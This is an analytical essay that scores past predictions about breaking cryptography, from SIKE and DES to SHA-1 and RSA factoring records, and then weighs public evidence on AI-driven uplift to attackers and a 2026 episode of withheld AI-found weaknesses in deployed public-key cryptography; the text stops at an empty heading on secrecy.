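In a conference talk on *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2023) said the best general attack on SIDH had been thought to take about p^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer and p^(1/6) on a quantum one, where p is a large prime that every user shares. In the smallest version of SIKE, which is based on SIDH, p has 434 bits, so an attacker with an ordinary computer would have needed about 2^108 steps. On 5 July 2022, NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition. Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru posted an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. A later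 version of the paper reduced that to ten minutes.

Longer keys would not have protected SIKE from the Castryck-Decru attack. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that the attack broke the three larger versions in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. Moving from the smallest version to the largest, which has a 751-bit prime, should have made the old attack about 2^79 times slower, but it made the new attack only about 20 times slower.

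The break of SIDH came from mathematics, not better hardware. To agree on a key, each of the two parties in SIDH publishes where its secret route sends certain points on the starting curve. Cryptographers had known for years that this was extra information, and two earlier attacks had worked on variants of the scheme or on reused keys. Castryck and Decru used an existing theorem by Ernst Kani to recover the secret from this information.

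Schneier wrote in *SIKE Broken* (2022) that the algorithm was "just broken, really badly". But SIKE was only a candidate, so few people depended on it, and the competition worked as NIST intended. It is more worrying that SIDH had survived eleven years of attacks by specialists, because the same kind of evidence supports the lattice problems behind ML-KEM, although many more people have studied lattices.

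### DNA against DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, was the usual symmetric cipher before AES. Its 56-bit keys allow only about 7 × 10^16 possibilities, and people who wanted to demonstrate a new kind of computer often chose it as their target.

Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, had recently solved a small route-finding problem with DNA when *Breaking DES Using a Molecular Computer* (Boneh, Lipton and Dunworth, 1995) proposed using DNA to break the DES cipher. Strands of DNA would stand for candidate keys, and a series of laboratory steps would carry out the cipher on all of them at once. Boneh and colleagues estimated that an attacker with one message and its encrypted form could find the key in about four months. If the attacker could choose the message, they thought it would take a day, after some preparation. They said the approach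 would work on any cipher with keys shorter than 64 bits.

*On Applying Molecular Computation to the Data Encryption Standard* (1999) gives a more detailed plan and estimates that about a gram of DNA on a tabletop machine might be enough to find a key, even with many errors. But by 2007 nobody had carried out the search in a laboratory, and researchers were still trying to get a proof of concept working on two-bit messages.

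In 1995, an analyst could have dismissed the long-term threat from DNA computers without knowing any chemistry. A DNA computer still tries every key, and each key needs its own molecules. If a gram is enough for 56-bit keys, 128-bit keys need 2^72 grams, which is nearly the mass of the Earth's atmosphere. Breaking 56-bit keys was more plausible, but ordinary chips could already do that without the risk of DNA strands binding to the wrong partners.

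### TWINKLE

The number field sieve has two steps that require heavy computation. The sieving step collects relations by searching for numbers that factor entirely into small primes. The matrix step then determines which relations to combine. In May 1999 Adi Shamir, one of RSA's three inventors, announced TWINKLE, an optical device for the sieving step.

Each cell of the device has a light-emitting diode and handles one small prime. The device steps through candidate numbers, one per clock tick, and a cell lights up whenever its prime divides the candidate. Cells for larger primes shine more brightly. When the total light passes a threshold, the candidate probably splits into small primes and is worth keeping.

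RSA's *Questions and Answers* (1999) gave Shamir's estimate that each of his factoring devices would do the sieving of 100 to 1,000 PCs and cost about $5,000 when made in quantity. Silverman agreed on the speed in *An Analysis of Shamir's Factoring Device* (1999), a commentary for RSA's laboratory, but listed practical difficulties, including a clock rate of 10 GHz and the need to build each device across an entire wafer.

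TWINKLE, a sieving device proposed in 1999, was expected to threaten 512-bit keys, but ordinary workstations were used to break them later that year. For 768-bit keys, Lenstra and Shamir calculated in 2000 that a large organisation would need 5,000 of the devices, 80,000 standard PCs and about nine months. The proposal no longer looked cheap, because TWINKLE sped up only the sieving. A 768-bit key was also later broken without TWINKLE, and nobody has publicly reported building the device.

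### The alarm over Bernstein's circuits

The next scare began with the matrix step. In autumn 2001, Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who now bets on the arrival of quantum computers, published what *Factoring Friction* (McLellan, 2002) called a brief research proposal. He pointed out that nearly all the memory in a conventional computer sits idle while a few processors do the work. For about the same money, one could build a grid of tiny processors that each hold a little of the data and all work at once.

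He measured cost as the price of the machine multiplied by the time it runs. By that measure, he calculated, attackers could factor numbers 3.01 times as long as before. The result was asymptotic, but people applied it to real keys and worried, because researchers had already factored a 512-bit key, and three times 512 is well over 1,024, the length that careful users had chosen.

In March 2002 Marc Briceno, who posted as Lucky Green, told a large security mailing list that Bernstein's work had practical implications for "the overwhelming majority of deployed systems". *Experts Debate Risks to Crypto* (Fisher, 2002) reports that Briceno had revoked all his 1,024-bit keys. Some experts put the price of a suitable machine at nearly $1 billion, and Briceno argued that the NSA would have been negligent not to build it. He kept arguing in *1024-bit RSA keys in danger of compromise* (Green, 2002)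 after a reader replied that Bernstein himself had called the improvement asymptotic.

Bruce Schneier told Fisher that he didn't believe anyone could build Bernstein's factoring machine, and that nobody knew at what key length the savings would begin. *Schneier on Bernstein factoring machine* (2002) quotes his April newsletter, in which he repeated that there was no reason to panic.

In June, Lenstra, Shamir and colleagues replied in *Analysis of Bernstein's Factorization Circuit*. They accepted Bernstein's costs for the circuits but found the comparison unfair, because he had changed the measure of cost without optimizing the older method for it. After that adjustment, the circuits let attackers factor numbers 1.17 times as long, or about 600 bits instead of 512. Lenstra and his colleagues also doubted the measure. By Bernstein's definition, a $1 million machine that takes 50 years has the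 same cost as a $50 million machine that takes one year, but someone with a secret to protect should worry much more about the second if the attacker can afford it.

Lenstra and colleagues improved the circuit. A device costing a few thousand dollars could do the matrix step for a 1,024-bit key within a day, under an optimistic assumption about the size of the matrix. They concluded that the security of RSA depended entirely on the sieving step and that 1,024-bit keys were as safe as many people believed. They thought sieving would take 30 million PCs at least a year.

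In *The most serious Lenstra-Shamir-Tomlinson-Tromer error*, Bernstein objected strongly that the four researchers' estimate for sieving assumed the cheapest way to do a great many operations was to buy a great many PCs. Chip designers, Bernstein wrote, had often done such work at vastly lower cost.

### TWIRL

Two of the people he was arguing with, Shamir and Eran Tromer, showed that he was right about that, at least on paper. By February 2003 they were circulating a draft of *Factoring Large Numbers with the TWIRL Device* (Shamir and Tromer). TWIRL does the same job as TWINKLE, but it uses ordinary silicon and checks thousands of candidates per clock cycle instead of one.

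Shamir and Tromer estimated that a working cluster would take up three silicon wafers, at $5,000 each, and need 194 years to do all the sieving for a 1,024-bit key. With 194 clusters, the sieving would take a year and the wafers would cost $2.9 million. They raised this to $10 million to cover packaging, power, cooling and mistakes, and added about $20 million for the initial design. They warned that it was hard to name anything that would stop a well-funded organisation from breaking 1,024-bit keys "within the next few years".

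No such break has become public in the 23 years since. On the project's web page, *The TWIRL integer factorization device*, Tromer calls the design hypothetical because nobody has built it. TWIRL seemed to refute the forecast that 1,024-bit keys would last another 15 to 20 years, but that forecast was correct as far as anyone outside the intelligence agencies knows.

The design may be sound, but no TWIRL is publicly known to have been built, most likely because nobody had a good enough reason to pay for one. RSA's $50,000 prize for factoring a 768-bit number was far less than the $20 million design cost, and an attacker could steal most secrets for much less than the price of a TWIRL. Breaking shorter keys was also becoming less valuable as defenders moved to 2,048-bit keys. An intelligence agency might have considered the machine worth the money, but it wouldn't have announced the result.

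The cost of attacking 1,024-bit keys is still falling. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports cheaper ways to factor them and to forge signatures, neither of which threatens 2,048-bit keys. The prediction about TWIRL has not come true, but it could still come true late.

### A one-in-seven chance

In 2015 Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Waterloo, estimated a one-in-seven chance that RSA-2048 would be broken by 2026. According to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*, RSA-2048 was unbroken on 1 December 2026, and the public record for factoring was 896 bits.

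Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance to an event that did not happen. Critics may count this as a false alarm, but a single result is very weak evidence about whether his odds were sensible. Suppose a rival had put the chance at one in 70. The rival would have given the actual outcome a probability of 98.6%, compared with Mosca's 85.7%, so the outcome was only 1.15 times as likely under the rival's forecast. About 20 independent events, each forecast at one in seven, would all have to fail to happen before luck became an unlikely explanation.

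His estimate was useful because it was a probability. A defender with secrets worth protecting for decades could reasonably spend money to avoid a one-in-seven risk, and would not have wasted it just because the risk didn't materialise.

### The DES machine

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who had introduced public-key cryptography the year before, criticized the new Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 for its short key. They described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys per second. It could try every key in 20 hours, and they estimated it would cost $20 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford.

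The estimated cost of a machine to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES) kept falling. A detailed 1993 plan described a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average, plus about $500,000 for development. Nobody is known to have built it. DES was still the standard in 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. The group wanted to settle an argument about the security of DES that 21 years of calculations on paper had not resolved.

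Diffie and Hellman were right about the key length, but their price may have been too low. The 1998 machine tested about 90 billion keys per second, so it cost about a seventh as much as the 1977 design for the same speed, although chips had improved by far more than a factor of seven in those 21 years. Some of the difference is because the 1998 machine was a small project on a tight budget, but critics who called the 1977 figure optimistic were probably right. Any underestimate mattered little, because even a price ten times higher would have dropped below $20 million within a few years, and the key length could not change.

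On 5 May 1999, the security specialist Geer (1999) wrote that within four months both DES and 512-bit RSA had become breakable by a single wealthy individual. Both claims turned out to be true, though they rested on very different evidence. A real machine had already broken DES, while the RSA claim relied on TWINKLE, a factoring device proposed a few days earlier.

### MD5 and SHA-1

Defenders were just as slow to replace hash functions. In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision, two inputs with the same output, in the central component of MD5. This did not break the whole function, but he advised people to stop using it for signatures. A team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced collisions in the full function in 2004. The fake certificate authority followed in 2008, and the Flame malware came to light in 2012, sixteen years after Dobbertin's warning. Flame's developers could forge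 a Microsoft certificate because one of the company's licensing services still signed certificates with MD5.

Finding a collision in the SHA-1 hash function should have taken about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues published an attack that needed about 2^69. That was still too many for anyone to demonstrate the attack, so for years people could treat it as a theoretical problem.

In 2012, Jesse Walker of Intel estimated that computing a SHA-1 collision would cost $2.77 million that year, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, by which time a criminal gang might be able to afford it. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first collision in February 2017. Their computation would have cost about $110,000 at the cheapest cloud prices, while Walker's figures imply about $275,000 for that year. His estimate was too high by a factor of 2.5, which is very good for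 a five-year prediction on this subject.

In January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two files begins. Forging a certificate usually requires this kind. They estimated the cost at about $45,000.

The main browsers began refusing SHA-1 certificates twelve years after Wang's attack and only weeks before the 2017 collision. Plenty of other software continued to accept SHA-1.

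### A pattern or a set of famous stories

The errors seem to fall into groups by cause. New algorithms produced the worst surprises, as with RSA-129 and SIKE. The special machines came late or never, because somebody had to want one enough to pay for it. Forecasters did best when they already knew the attack and had to predict only its price at a slightly larger size or a few years later, as Walker did. The latest records also fit this pattern. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation.

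A dozen cases that weren't chosen at random can't support this rule, though it would be convenient for quantum forecasts, which depend on both new algorithms and a machine that somebody has to pay for. A history of famous predictions makes forecasters look worse than they are. People retell the story of RSA-129 because the estimate of 40 quadrillion years is absurd, but they rarely mention the accurate forecast about 512-bit keys in the paper that made the story famous.

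Secrecy biases the sample in the other direction. If an agency secretly built a TWIRL in 2006, one of the apparent false alarms was a correct warning, but the public record would be the same.

Several of these "predictions" also never included a date. Rivest calculated the resources an attack would need with the best method known in 1977, and Shamir and Tromer calculated what a machine would cost to build. Readers turned these resource estimates into forecasts. It's hard to find a famous failed prediction that included both a year and a probability. Mosca gave both, and his forecast didn't clearly fail.

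A fairer sample would start with a complete list drawn up before the results were known. The 69 schemes that entered the first round of NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017 would be a good choice, because each came with a claimed security level. One could count how many fell below that level, and how soon, whether or not they made the news. For forecasts of dates, one could use every prediction in a yearly survey such as the Global Risk Institute's. The scorer would need to define a break in advance and keep unresolved predictions on the list. Twenty experts' forecasts about the same quantum computer would count for much less than twenty independent tests, since they will mostly be right or wrong together.

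The record of factoring achievements is fairly complete, though the record of predictions about them is not, and it gives reason to be cautious about trend lines. The largest number factored rose from 426 bits in 1994 to 768 in 2009, or about 22 bits a year. At that rate, 1,024-bit keys would have been broken around 2021. Instead, progress slowed to about 6 bits a year, and the dates in *Integer Factoring Records* show that almost exactly ten years passed before the next record. A forecaster using the slower rate in 2020 would have expected an 896-bit factorisation in about 2031.

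On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis, who in 2021 had challenged Schnorr to produce some factors, published the factors of RSA-896. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second record in 16 days, after six years without one. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The underlying method was still the number field sieve. *New RSA number factored* (Cook) uses a rough formula to estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 10 billion times the effort of RSA-260, so the unexpected result brought the keys in use only slightly closer to danger.

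The table scores the main cases by what is publicly known. "Early" means that the attack came sooner than predicted.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome | Score | Main cause of the error or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years | 1977 | Volunteers factored the 129-digit RSA-129 in 1994 | Early | Better algorithms |
| A $20 million machine could break DES in a day | 1977 | A machine costing under $250,000 found a key in 1998 | Right, heeded late | Slow defenders; the original price was probably too low |
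| A few million dollars could break a 512-bit RSA key within months | 1994 | Researchers factored one in 1999 | Right | None of importance |
| A DNA computer could break DES in four months | 1995 | Ordinary chips did it first | Never | Laboratory difficulties and cheaper chips |
| MD5 was no longer safe for signatures | 1996 | Fake certificate authority in 2008, Flame in 2012 | Right, heeded late | Slow defenders |
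| TWINKLE would put 512-bit keys in danger, and later 768-bit ones | 1999–2000 | Both fell to ordinary computers, in 1999 and 2009 | Never, for the device | Hardware cost; the device sped up only one step |
| 1,024-bit RSA keys would last 15 to 20 years | About 2000–2003 | No public break by December 2026 | Right | None known |
| Bernstein's circuits had compromised 1,024-bit RSA keys | 2002 | No public break by December 2026 | False alarm | People applied an asymptotic result to real keys |
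| TWIRL could do the sieving for a 1,024-bit key in a year for $10 million, plus design costs | 2003 | Nobody has publicly built one | Never, so far | Nobody had enough reason to pay |
| SHA-1 was weaker than its designers intended | 2005 | Collisions in 2017 and 2020 | Right, heeded late | Slow defenders |
| The smallest version of SIKE would take about 2^108 steps to break | 2011–2022 | An hour on one processor core in 2022 | Early | A new algorithm |
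| A SHA-1 collision would cost $173,000 by 2018 | 2012 | About $110,000 in 2017 | Nearly right | Computation became cheap slightly sooner |
| One chance in seven that RSA-2048 would fall by 2026 | 2015 | Unbroken on 1 December 2026 | Can't be scored alone | None shown |

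## AI as a source of new attacks: measured gains and withheld findings

Weis factored RSA-896 with Claude's help. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) credits Claude with coordinating the computers, not with discovering an algorithm, so a skilled programmer could presumably have done the same job more slowly. In that case, the AI only saved time and labour. Security researchers call this kind of gain uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with a new tool beyond what they could do without it.

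### How to measure uplift

Showing that an AI model can break into a computer doesn't establish much uplift, because many people and programs already can. Uplift has to be measured against the attacker's best alternative, which might be an older model, free hacking software or the black market. A model that found zero-days for $5,000 each, half the lowest price RAND reported, would be a great help to a small criminal gang but much less help to an intelligence service that already has a stock of them.

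How much an attacker gains from speeding up one step also depends on how much of the total time that step takes. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours: 20 to find a flaw in the target's software, 60 to write a program that exploits it, and 20 to move through the network to the data. A tool that finds flaws instantly cuts the total to 80 hours, while one that writes exploits ten times faster cuts it to 46.

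Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues published Google DeepMind's framework for judging AI's hacking abilities in 2025 as *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, picked out seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the stages where the time, skill or money required usually stops people. Then they wrote 50 test challenges covering the different stages. A model that greatly reduces what one of the difficult stages requires may let in attackers who could never have managed the whole attack, while help with a stage that was already easy changes little. Defenders can also use the results to see which stage they now have to make difficult in some other way.

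How a model is released also matters, because a company can close the accounts of API customers who misuse it but loses that control once anyone can download the weights.

Defenders can use the same tool to find their own flaws first, but how much they gain depends on how quickly they can fix them. A browser maker can release a fix within days, whereas replacing a signature scheme in chips, certificates and software takes years. A tool that helps attackers and defenders equally when it finds browser flaws could therefore favour attackers for a long time when it finds a flaw in a signature scheme.

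DeepMind's framework doesn't fit cryptography well, because nearly all the difficulty of an attack may lie in coming up with the idea. Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE took little computation to run, but nobody had found it in eleven years. If an AI model produces an idea of that kind, the next attacker needs only a description of the attack, not the model. Controlling access to the model is then no longer enough, and somebody also has to decide who can see the result.

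### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known public case concerns ordinary software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their own software. Calling a product too dangerous to release also promotes it, so people had good reason to want an outside opinion.

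In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend set by earlier models. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Finding a flaw means noticing that a program mishandles some input. Exploiting it means constructing an input that makes the program do what the attacker wants, which may involve getting past several layers of protection. Progress in exploitation is much easier to measure, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A count of flaws found is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many programs someone ran the model on and how much they spent. It also doesn't measure how many of the flaws matter or how many a cheaper tool would have found in the same code.

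In the imaginary 100-hour intrusion, the gain that matters is the one in exploitation. Such a gain can help even attackers who never discover a flaw themselves. When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and many users take weeks to install the new one. An attacker who can write an exploit in an afternoon can attack everyone who has not yet updated.

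Being seven months ahead of trend means that, at the earlier rate of progress, an equally capable model would have arrived about seven months later. Defenders who had planned around that rate lost about seven months of preparation. One model isn't enough evidence to tell whether progress has permanently sped up or jumped once, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2028. The review was also limited to public information. Most researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so they couldn't measure uplift most directly, by comparing how the same people did on the same tasks with and without it.

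Defenders had exclusive use of such a model for about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. From then on, an attacker's access depended on how well those safeguards worked.

Later evidence is mixed in quality. In November 2026, *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment. The warning is a forecast and doesn't measure what AI adds. Cryptography provides firmer evidence. Google DeepMind's agents found two weaknesses in systems that use 1,024-bit RSA keys, though the agents worked under human supervision and the keys were already obsolete. Until December, the public record showed AI making known kinds of attack easier, with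 no sign of an attack on the public-key cryptography that most people use.

### From rumour to joint statement

In late November, Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to codebreaking. According to Newsroom America, Elon Musk and others passed the claim on, and within days it had become a rumour that AI could factor large numbers, which would break RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published its lattice papers. People could now attach the rumour to real research, although the papers had nothing to do with factoring.

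On Wednesday 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. (SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for advanced AI.) Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning is "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

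The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the White House's cyber office, saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and both AI companies, backed the advice to move quickly (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, used more dramatic language, posting that Cloudflare had received a briefing and that "it's a big deal" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). When asked what was at risk, he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was.

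Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse confirmed to journalists on Thursday that it was new and valid, that it affected algorithms in use, and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

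NIST also issued a statement that day. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the statement was no help on the main point. NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, which seems to mean the published lattice papers. It referred to the older algorithms only as "quantum-vulnerable", which covers both RSA and elliptic curves.

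On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". They said that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, and that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

By then people were mixing official statements with guesses and anonymous tips. The table separates them.

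| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI models found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography in use | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own research |
| The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own research |
| The discovery is new and valid | Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC | Classified information from the US |
| RSA and elliptic curves should both be treated as at risk | Matthew Prince of Cloudflare | A briefing, though he may have been giving cautious advice |
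| 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because of an attack on ordinary computers | Filippo Valsorda | Inference from the NSA's published documents |
| Somebody has broken P-256, one of those curves | Bruce Schneier | One unnamed source |
| RSA-2048 is not broken | The Financial Times | Two unnamed sources |
| Which algorithms are affected, how much weaker they are, and what an attack costs | Nobody in public | None |

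None of this includes evidence that an outsider could check. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports experts as saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. There was still no public evidence of this after the companies' statement, which confirmed a weakness but did not show an attack. The announcement nevertheless deserves more weight than Schnorr's claim, made alone in an unchecked paper, to have destroyed RSA, because two competing companies, three US agencies and a British one all agree that something is wrong.

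### What Valsorda inferred

The claim about 256-bit curves comes mainly from *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), a close reading of the NSA's technical advisory. Valsorda published it within hours and regretted drafting it in a hurry.

These curves protect a large share of internet traffic. P-256 is a NIST standard, and Curve25519 is an independent design used for key exchange as X25519 and for signatures as Ed25519. All have keys of about 256 bits, and before December cryptographers estimated their security at about 128 bits.

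In the advisory, the NSA told operators to inventory their algorithms and look particularly for ones it doesn't approve. Its examples included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the signature family that includes Ed25519, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses special curves of about the same size. The examples also included DSA and outdated forms of Diffie-Hellman, two older methods that have almost disappeared from the web. RSA was not among the examples. The NSA suggested P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for root certificates.

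Valsorda concluded that the discovery probably concerned 256-bit curves, because the larger curves were acceptable, the smaller ones were not, and RSA was fine for now. He also argued that it was a classical attack, because the NSA had described it as a significant threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". He reasoned that a new quantum algorithm would fit that description only if somebody had also made great progress towards a quantum computer, and nobody had mentioned any.

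Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reached a similar conclusion from the same passage. The NSA's advice had surprised him at first, because the post-quantum algorithms are newer and one might expect AI to find more flaws in them. He later added that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256.

He warned twice that cryptographers use "broken" for any algorithm that turns out weaker than it should be. An algorithm that is broken in this sense may still be impractical to attack. Suppose an attack reduced the work of breaking P-256 from 2^128 steps to 2^110. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a billion machines doing a trillion steps per second each would still need about 41,000 years to break one key. If the attack took 2^80 steps, a million such machines would need two weeks. People who haven't seen the withheld finding don't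 know which of these examples is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

### Other explanations for the list

The most effective objection to Valsorda's inference came the same day from Hurst (2026), another practitioner, who says he trusts Valsorda's judgement. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, he points out that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The NSA would therefore have published much the same list with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin similarly note that the agency hadn't approved any of the listed methods for national security systems in the first place and didn't describe them as broken.

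This makes the list much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the NSA would certainly have written it if P-256 had a new weakness, and had a 95% chance of writing it if there were none. Seeing the list then raises the odds of a weakness by only about 5%. A list that departed from standing policy would be far more informative.

One of the advisory's two small departures is that the NSA allowed hybrid key exchange, which combines an old method with ML-KEM. Valsorda says this went against all the agency's previous recommendations and takes it as a sign of great haste. The permission is good evidence of urgency, but it doesn't help identify the algorithm. The most widely available hybrid uses X25519, one of the curves he thinks has failed, and relies on ML-KEM to keep the connection safe if he is right.

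The other is a footnote conceding that 2,048-bit RSA keys may still be necessary for some older systems. RSA-2048 is weaker than a 256-bit curve against the ordinary attacks known before December, so the exception would be odd if the NSA had been thinking only of strength against those attacks. But the NSA may have made it just because some old equipment can't handle anything else, as it said, so the footnote counts only slightly in Valsorda's favour.

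Other explanations don't involve the curves. The lattice papers were an obvious candidate on 2 December, but Whitehouse's comments made that unlikely and the companies' statement ruled it out. Rumour favoured factoring, but bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that two people familiar with the matter said the research hadn't broken RSA-2048. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. He also offered a more optimistic possibility, that somebody had proved factoring to be hard for ordinary computers. But the acceptance of RSA is part of the same standing policy as the rest of the list, so it should be discounted as evidence to the same degree.

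Prince's advice could be consistent with the Financial Times, though the two seem to conflict. If he knows the answer and has promised to keep it secret, he has a good reason to name both of the main possibilities. His advice would also be sensible if he knew only that something in one of them had failed.

A better argument for elliptic curves is by elimination and doesn't depend on the list. The companies said that moving to the post-quantum standards solves the problem. Those standards replace public-key cryptography and leave AES alone, so the weakness is presumably in public-key cryptography. The main public-key methods in use on the internet are RSA and elliptic curves, since the older kinds of Diffie-Hellman have mostly gone. If the Financial Times is right about RSA, that leaves elliptic curves. Schneier's source agrees with this conclusion, though not necessarily independently. Valsorda's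 post had been circulating for most of a day by the time Schneier heard the tip, and the source might have read it and passed the guess along as news.

The process of elimination doesn't fully rule out RSA-2048, which could be weaker than people thought without being broken in the sense the newspaper's sources meant. Still, some weakness in elliptic curves is the most likely explanation of the public evidence. It is less certain that the weakness affects 256-bit curves in particular, because that claim depends more heavily on one anonymous source and on the list.

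The argument that the attack runs on ordinary computers is reasonable but unproved. The NSA's recommendation of P-384 as a stopgap also supports it, because P-384's longer keys would add little protection against a quantum attack. Whitehouse's refusal to say whether quantum computers were involved isn't evidence either way, because he would have refused whatever the answer was.

Valsorda inferred that ML-KEM and ML-DSA were unaffected, partly because the NSA had mentioned its usual demand for their largest versions only in a footnote. Three days later, the companies confirmed that the findings don't affect the standards. This is only a partial test of his method, since the NSA was telling everyone to adopt the standards, which made the prediction fairly easy.

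Valsorda's reading of the phrase "immediate and widespread" has less support. He suggested that the threat might be immediate but not widespread if only a few organisations could afford the attack. The next day Whitehouse said there was "no immediate threat". The agencies may simply have written a clumsy sentence. But Whitehouse also said that exploiting the discovery would remain "the domain of national security", which fits Valsorda's idea of an attack that only governments could afford.

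Some experts think people are reading too much into the documents. Soghoian mentions Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, who calls the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Hurst's explanation is that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly its systems change. This explains the urgency well and may be why the NSA's advice sounded the way it did, but it can't be the full explanation, because the companies have since confirmed that they found specific weaknesses.

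### How people misread the design of DES

Outsiders also tried to infer the NSA's intentions in the 1970s, and in that case they eventually learned the truth. IBM designed DES with advice from the NSA, but neither explained how IBM had chosen the S-boxes, eight tables that the cipher uses to scramble data. Critics suspected that the NSA had used them to hide a back door.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which RAND gives as an example of a long-kept secret. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. The technique worked well against many ciphers of the time but surprisingly badly against DES. Attacking the full DES cipher took about 2^47 chosen messages, and even small changes to its S-boxes would have made the attack much easier.

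Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for its design secret, because publishing them would have revealed the technique and removed an advantage the United States had over other countries.

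The critics were right that the unexplained tables hid something, but it made DES stronger rather than weaker, as they had suspected it would. They had better reason to suspect the key length, which was public. A US Senate inquiry found in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough, and the short key eventually made DES useless.

By contrast, in 2014 NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a back door in it. Some cryptographers had suspected this since 2007. An analyst can therefore learn from official behaviour that an agency knows something, but past cases are a poor guide to what it knows or whom the knowledge helps.

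The NSA's advice on elliptic curves has puzzled people before. According to SMBlog, the agency encouraged everyone to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. In 2015 it told those who hadn't yet switched not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare for post-quantum algorithms instead. The list of approved algorithms that followed, CNSA 1.0, already left out the curve P-256. Some people wondered at the time whether the NSA had found a weakness in it. If it had, the AI companies have rediscovered that weakness. Otherwise, the omission was a false clue in 2015, which is a reason to be careful about treating the same omission as a clue now.

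Soghoian says the question underlying all the others is whether intelligence agencies already knew about the weaknesses, and that only people with access to classified information can answer it. The companies' remark that the weaknesses had "always existed" is true of any mathematical fact and doesn't show who knew about them. The answer also matters for judging how much uplift AI provided. If the NSA and its foreign counterparts already had the attack, the models gave them little, and the main change is that other people may soon have it too.

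### The dispute over secrecy

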